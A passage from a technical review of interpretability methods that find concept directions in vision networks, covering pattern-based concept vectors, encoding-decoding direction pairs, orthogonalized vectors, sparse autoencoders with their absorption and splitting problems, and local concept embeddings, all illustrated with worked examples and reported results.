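A low impurity score would not show that an axis encodes only its own concept, either. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that the score measures only what one concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. It misses extra information about the task itself, which the paper finds is the more common kind of leak. For instance, an "airplane" axis could have slightly higher values for airfields than for museums with the same number of airplanes. The network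 could then use the axis to recognize airfields directly, and an analyst would overestimate how much the network relies on airplanes.

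## Separating mixed directions in a trained network

Concept whitening replaces the network it is meant to explain, while other methods leave the activations unchanged and look for better directions in them.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

Analysts use concept activation vectors both to detect a concept and to add it, but the two tasks can require different vectors. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activations, and a distractor, meaning anything else that varies between pictures, adds (1, 1). A picture with an amount s of the concept and d of the distractor has activations (s + d, d). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives s, so the best detector is (1, −1).

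A step along this detector also lowers the second neuron's activation, which adding the concept does not. Because (1, −1) = 2 · (1, 0) − (1, 1), the step adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the distractor. TCAV can go wrong in the same way. If a class score depends only on the second neuron, adding the concept doesn't affect it. But the gradient (0, 1) gives a sensitivity of −0.71 along the unit-length detector, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the concept consistently lowers the score.

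Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose pattern-based vectors for adding concepts. An ordinary linear classifier predicts the label t from the activations a. They do the reverse and predict the activations from the label, by minimizing

Σ ‖a − t·h − b‖²

over all pictures, where b is a constant vector. The solution is h = cov(a, t) / var(t). If the label is simply "present" or "absent", h points along the difference between the two mean activations, which is also how *ConEx* computes its directions. In the example, the distractor cancels out if it is equally common with and without the concept, and h points along (1, 0).

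If the distractor is on average 0.5 higher in pictures with the concept, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), although the detector (1, −1) still measures the concept correctly. Pattern-based vectors are therefore unaffected by unrelated variation, but they include anything that tends to accompany the concept.

Pahde and colleagues tested their vectors by inserting concepts into pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recording how the activations changed. They used these changes as the true directions. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true directions than the classifiers' vectors. But the classifiers' vectors were better at distinguishing pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

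Another experiment used networks trained on artificial birds, where a single body part defined each class, so the networks had to use these parts. Pattern-based vectors gave the clearest possible TCAV scores for VGG16, EfficientNet and ResNet18, but classifiers' vectors did so only for ResNet18.

Finally, they trained networks to stop relying on the timestamp by penalizing the gradient along its pattern-based direction. In VGG16, the share of the decision that a separate attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26. With the best classifier's vector, it fell only to 0.54. In ResNet18, accuracy on pictures that all had a timestamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier's vector. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from 0.84 to 0.76, apparently because the pattern-based correction also suppressed something useful. None of the classifiers' vectors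 lowered it by more than 0.02.

### Learning both directions without labels

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) learns two directions for each concept. The decoding direction w detects the concept, and the encoding direction s adds it. Decoding in this sense does not produce a picture. Ideally, w · s = 1, and w is perpendicular to every distractor and to the encoding directions of all other concepts. In the example above, w = (1, −1) and s = (1, 0) meet these conditions.

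The method needs no labels for training:

1. It records the activations at every position in many pictures.
2. It learns a set of detectors that assign each position to only a few groups. Further loss terms favour clear yes-or-no answers and prevent groups from becoming empty or too large.
3. For each detector, it computes z = w · a at the positions where the detector finds its concept, and estimates the encoding direction as s = cov(a, z) / var(z).
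4. It adjusts all the directions together. One loss term makes each detector perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding directions. Another shifts the activations to a point where every detector is undecided and rewards directions for which the network's class prediction is then also as uncertain as possible.
5. Afterwards, it names each detector by comparing the areas it finds with areas that people labelled in the same collection of pictures. Training does not use these labels.

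Step 3 leaves out positions without the concept because some concepts exclude each other. A position that shows a car does not show a tree, so across all positions, more car goes with less tree. A car direction estimated from all positions would therefore also remove trees.

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations with three concepts and two distractors. It recovered the encoding directions almost perfectly, and the detectors measured the amount of each concept, on a scale from 0 to 5, with a typical error of 0.06. Without the term for perpendicular detectors, the error was 0.31. The test favoured the method because the artificial data followed the model the method assumes.

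A test for real networks, where the true directions are unknown, changed the pixels of a picture to increase a detector's response and tracked how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement, or an angle of less than about 45 degrees. This is good agreement for spaces with hundreds of dimensions, but a direction 45 degrees off can still include other concepts. The share was also about 90% without the term for perpendicular detectors, so this test doesn't show that the term helps in real networks.

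The next table compares 512 learned directions in ResNet18 with its 512 single neurons and with principal components. Precision is the share of positions a detector detects that match its assigned name, and recall is the share of positions labelled with that name that it detects. Influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a step along a direction raises or lowers class probabilities.

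| Directions | Positions with at least one find | Precision | Recall | Different concepts named | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pairs | 86% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 269 | 0.63 |
| Single neurons | 49% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 204 | 0.69 |
| Principal components | 77% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 63 | 0.74 |

The learned detectors mix concepts less than single neurons do, but their directions have slightly less influence on the output. The number of named concepts depends on a lenient threshold, since a detector gets a name if the overlap between its area and the labelled area is more than 4% of their combined area. The low recall suggests that many detectors find only one variety of a concept.

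With both directions, an analyst can explain a single prediction. If a unit step along a concept's encoding direction raises a class score by 0.5, and the detector finds 3 units more of the concept at some position than in a neutral baseline, the concept contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at that position. (For the whole image, the network averages over all positions.)

### Making correlated directions perpendicular

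Pattern-based vectors mix concepts that often occur together. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the vector for neckties resembles the one for moustaches because both are common in pictures of men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train the vectors of all the concepts together and penalize any overlap:

Loss = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

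Here L_CAV is the loss for pattern-based vectors, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of C is one concept's vector scaled to length one, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between vectors. The penalty for two vectors is zero if they are perpendicular and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if their similarity is 0.6. Analysts can also weight pairs differently.

For 40 concepts in VGG16 and ResNet18, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular. The average AUC for detecting the concepts changed little, although it rose for some concepts and fell for others. In VGG16, "pale skin" improved most and "young" worsened most, perhaps because the old vector for "young" had relied on features that accompany youth. Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but the AUC dropped sharply at much larger values.

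The researchers used a diffusion autoencoder to see what the vectors add. Moving a face along the original necktie vector also added a moustache and glasses, while moving it along the perpendicular vector added the necktie and little else. In another test, they put timestamps on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also put white boxes on about 50% of the pictures with timestamps and 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the network's activations clearly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the network did well on pictures with and without timestamps.

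These results are encouraging, but perpendicular vectors are not always the right ones. The following two layers both produce vectors with a similarity of 0.6:

| | Concepts correlated in the pictures | Directions overlap in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| What a necktie adds | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| What a moustache adds | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| People with a necktie who have a moustache | 2/3 | 1/2 |
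| People without a necktie who have a moustache | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Necktie vector from mean activations | (1, 0.33) | (1, 0) |
| Necktie vector after equal rotation | (1, 0) | (0.95, −0.32) |

In the first layer, half of all people have a necktie and half have a moustache, and making the vectors perpendicular corrects the error. In the second layer, the original vector was correct, and a unit step along the new vector adds 1.19 units of necktie but also removes 0.40 units of moustache. The similarity between the vectors does not distinguish the two cases. An analyst could tell them apart by adding a necktie to a picture and recording how the activations change, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps.

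Some concepts should not have perpendicular directions. CelebA has labels for both "goatee" and "no beard", and a step that adds a goatee has to reduce "no beard". The analyst can lower the penalty for such pairs, but this requires deciding which correlations come from the concepts' meanings and which come only from the dataset.

### Several vectors from one neuron

Without labels, an analyst can start from a single neuron that responds to several things. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split such a neuron's responses as follows:

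1. They find the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most.
2. They average each picture's activations over all positions, which gives 2,048 numbers in the layer they studied, and measure the distances between pictures.
3. They merge nearby pictures into groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. This gives the number of groups.
4. They group the pictures again with k-means clustering, remove outliers and discard groups of fewer than five.
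5. They average the activations in each group and scale the result to length one.

Neuron 35 of an Inception V3 classifier responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced one vector for each. Three pictures of nets formed a third group, which was too small to keep. The result depends on the threshold. For neuron 1, a low threshold gave separate vectors for scuba divers and other underwater scenes, and a higher one combined them.

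To test the vectors, eight people looked at the pictures with the highest values along each one. They always found the picture that did not belong, and they agreed with the researchers' labels 97% of the time. This shows that the top pictures share a theme, but not that moving along a vector changes only that theme. The picture that did not belong also came from another vector of the same neuron, so people only had to tell apples from sports, for example. Removing outliers left only 52 of the 100 pictures for neuron 35, so its two vectors describe only about half of its strongest responses.

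Because the vectors are plain averages measured from the origin, they also have the weakness that Chen and colleagues described for off-centre layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches the whole layer at once. It turns the activations a into a much longer code f, in which most entries should be zero, and rebuilds the activations by adding up learned directions:

â = b + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

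Each entry fⱼ, called a feature, is zero or positive and sets how much of its direction dⱼ to add. In the original version, training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

with every dⱼ fixed at length one. The first term rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards using few features. With more features than neurons, the autoencoder can in principle give each concept its own direction even when the layer holds its concepts in superposition.

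The second term also shrinks every feature. If a concept has strength 3 and λ = 1, the loss (3 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 2.5, and a concept of strength 0.4 is set to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes a common alternative without this penalty, the top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k largest features for each input and sets the others to zero.

The penalty can also favour directions that do not match the concepts. Suppose every animal adds (1, 0) and dogs also add (0, 1), so a dog's activations are (1, 1).

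| Learned directions | Features for a dog | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| "Animal" (1, 0), "dog" (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both pairs rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" feature is zero for every dog, which researchers call absorption, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent dogs as animals. The "dog" direction is also mixed, since it adds "animal". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the pressure to use few features also favours combining concepts that often occur together into one feature.

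In a related problem, called splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as one for each kind of animal. An even larger autoencoder may bring the broad feature back. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives one example in which small and large autoencoders had a feature for a whole family of related inputs, but medium-sized ones did not. *C2R* (2026) attributes both absorption and splitting to the sparsity term, which is applied to each input separately, and adds a term that encourages consistent use of features across inputs.

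### How often sparse features go wrong

The best-known measurements of absorption use a simple language-model task, recognizing a word's first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers train a linear classifier for each letter, find the features that best indicate that letter, and count how often those features miss it. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates for larger and sparser autoencoders. They caution that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand and lack an estimate of false positives. The rates may also be quite different for concepts such as "striped".

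Features for images seem to be more mixed than features for text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text in one layer of a model that processes both. For images, this kind of score measures similarity among the pictures that activate a feature most, so 0.492 does not mean that half the features are mixed. The score can also be low for a good feature that represents something abstract, such as symmetry, because the pictures that activate it may have little else in common. There are few better measures, partly because of a lack of complex image data with known concepts for testing such features, which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes.

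*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that even imperfect features allow more precise changes to individual concepts than the original neurons do, especially when researchers weaken a feature instead of removing it.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visually compared features with neurons (raw channels) in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each feature or channel, they found the denoising steps at which it was most often among the most active. They generated a starting picture by adding its direction to the layer, then adjusted the picture's compressed code 100 times to make the feature or channel more active.

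The pictures for raw channels were hard to interpret. Channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and channel 1214 produced butterfly shapes at one denoising step and noise at two others. Feature 9984 of a sparse autoencoder produced diagonal strokes at every step tested. The training pictures that activated it most showed very different subjects but all had a diagonal composition. Feature 10331 produced human figures at two of three steps, and other features produced roses, cables and foam.

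The comparison suggests that the features are easier to interpret than the raw channels, but it is weak evidence of how much easier. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye and give detailed results for only two channels and two features. Three of these four examples come from outside the first 30 channels and features, on which they tuned the method, so they may not be typical. It is also unclear whether channel 25 mixes unrelated concepts, since the training pictures that activated it most were all of animals. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the poor pictures for raw channels partly to activations far above the usual range (14.3 for channel 25, compared with 3 to 5). However, feature 9984 still gave clear pictures at 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4.

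### Concepts with several directions

A concept may have several correct directions, but all these methods assume it has one. Suppose nearby cars add (2, 0) to a layer's activation and distant cars add (0, 2). If both are equally common, the difference between the mean activations with and without cars is (1, 1). Adding this difference to an activation adds half of what a nearby car adds and half of what a distant car adds, which matches neither.

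*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) looks for such cases by computing a separate vector for each picture. Given a picture with the concept's area marked, the method finds a vector v whose dot product with the activation a, v · a, is high at positions inside the area and low outside. It then clusters the vectors from many pictures. If the concept has a single direction, its vectors should form one compact group.

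In two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for nearby, medium-distance and distant cars. Four image classifiers had only the first two groups, possibly because their training photographs rarely show small, distant objects. The researchers chose the threshold for separating the groups by hand, so the number of groups depends partly on that choice.

The groups may also partly reflect the pictures' backgrounds. Each vector distinguishes an object from the background of one picture, so two similar cars can have different vectors because one is on a road and the other is in front of a house. Vectors for people formed groups for surfing, skiing and tennis, which could represent different poses or just water, snow and courts. Placing the same person on different backgrounds would help distinguish these explanations.

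Different concepts also shared regions. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors for 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals together and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. For example, a cluster of six cars, three trucks and a bus has a purity of 0.6. The table gives the average over all clusters, weighted by size:

| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last layer |
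|---|---|---|---|
| SWIN (classifier) | – | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet (classifier) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ViT (classifier) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| MobileNetV3 (classifier) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| DETR (detector) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| YOLOv5 (detector) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Even in the best layer, 39% of the vectors were in a cluster where another concept was more common. Smaller clusters would be purer, but the clustering stops before clusters become very small. In a test without clusters, more than 20% of the vectors closest to a given one still belonged to a different concept. The classifiers separated concepts best in their last layer, while the detectors did so earlier.

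Cars, trucks and buses overlapped in all six networks. Some of this overlap came from labelling errors that marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. The label "truck" also covers vans, pickups and articulated lorries, some of which look more like cars or buses than like each other. Making the vectors for "car" and "truck" perpendicular would not fix this, because a pickup would still lie between them. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest correcting the labels and dividing "truck" into narrower concepts.
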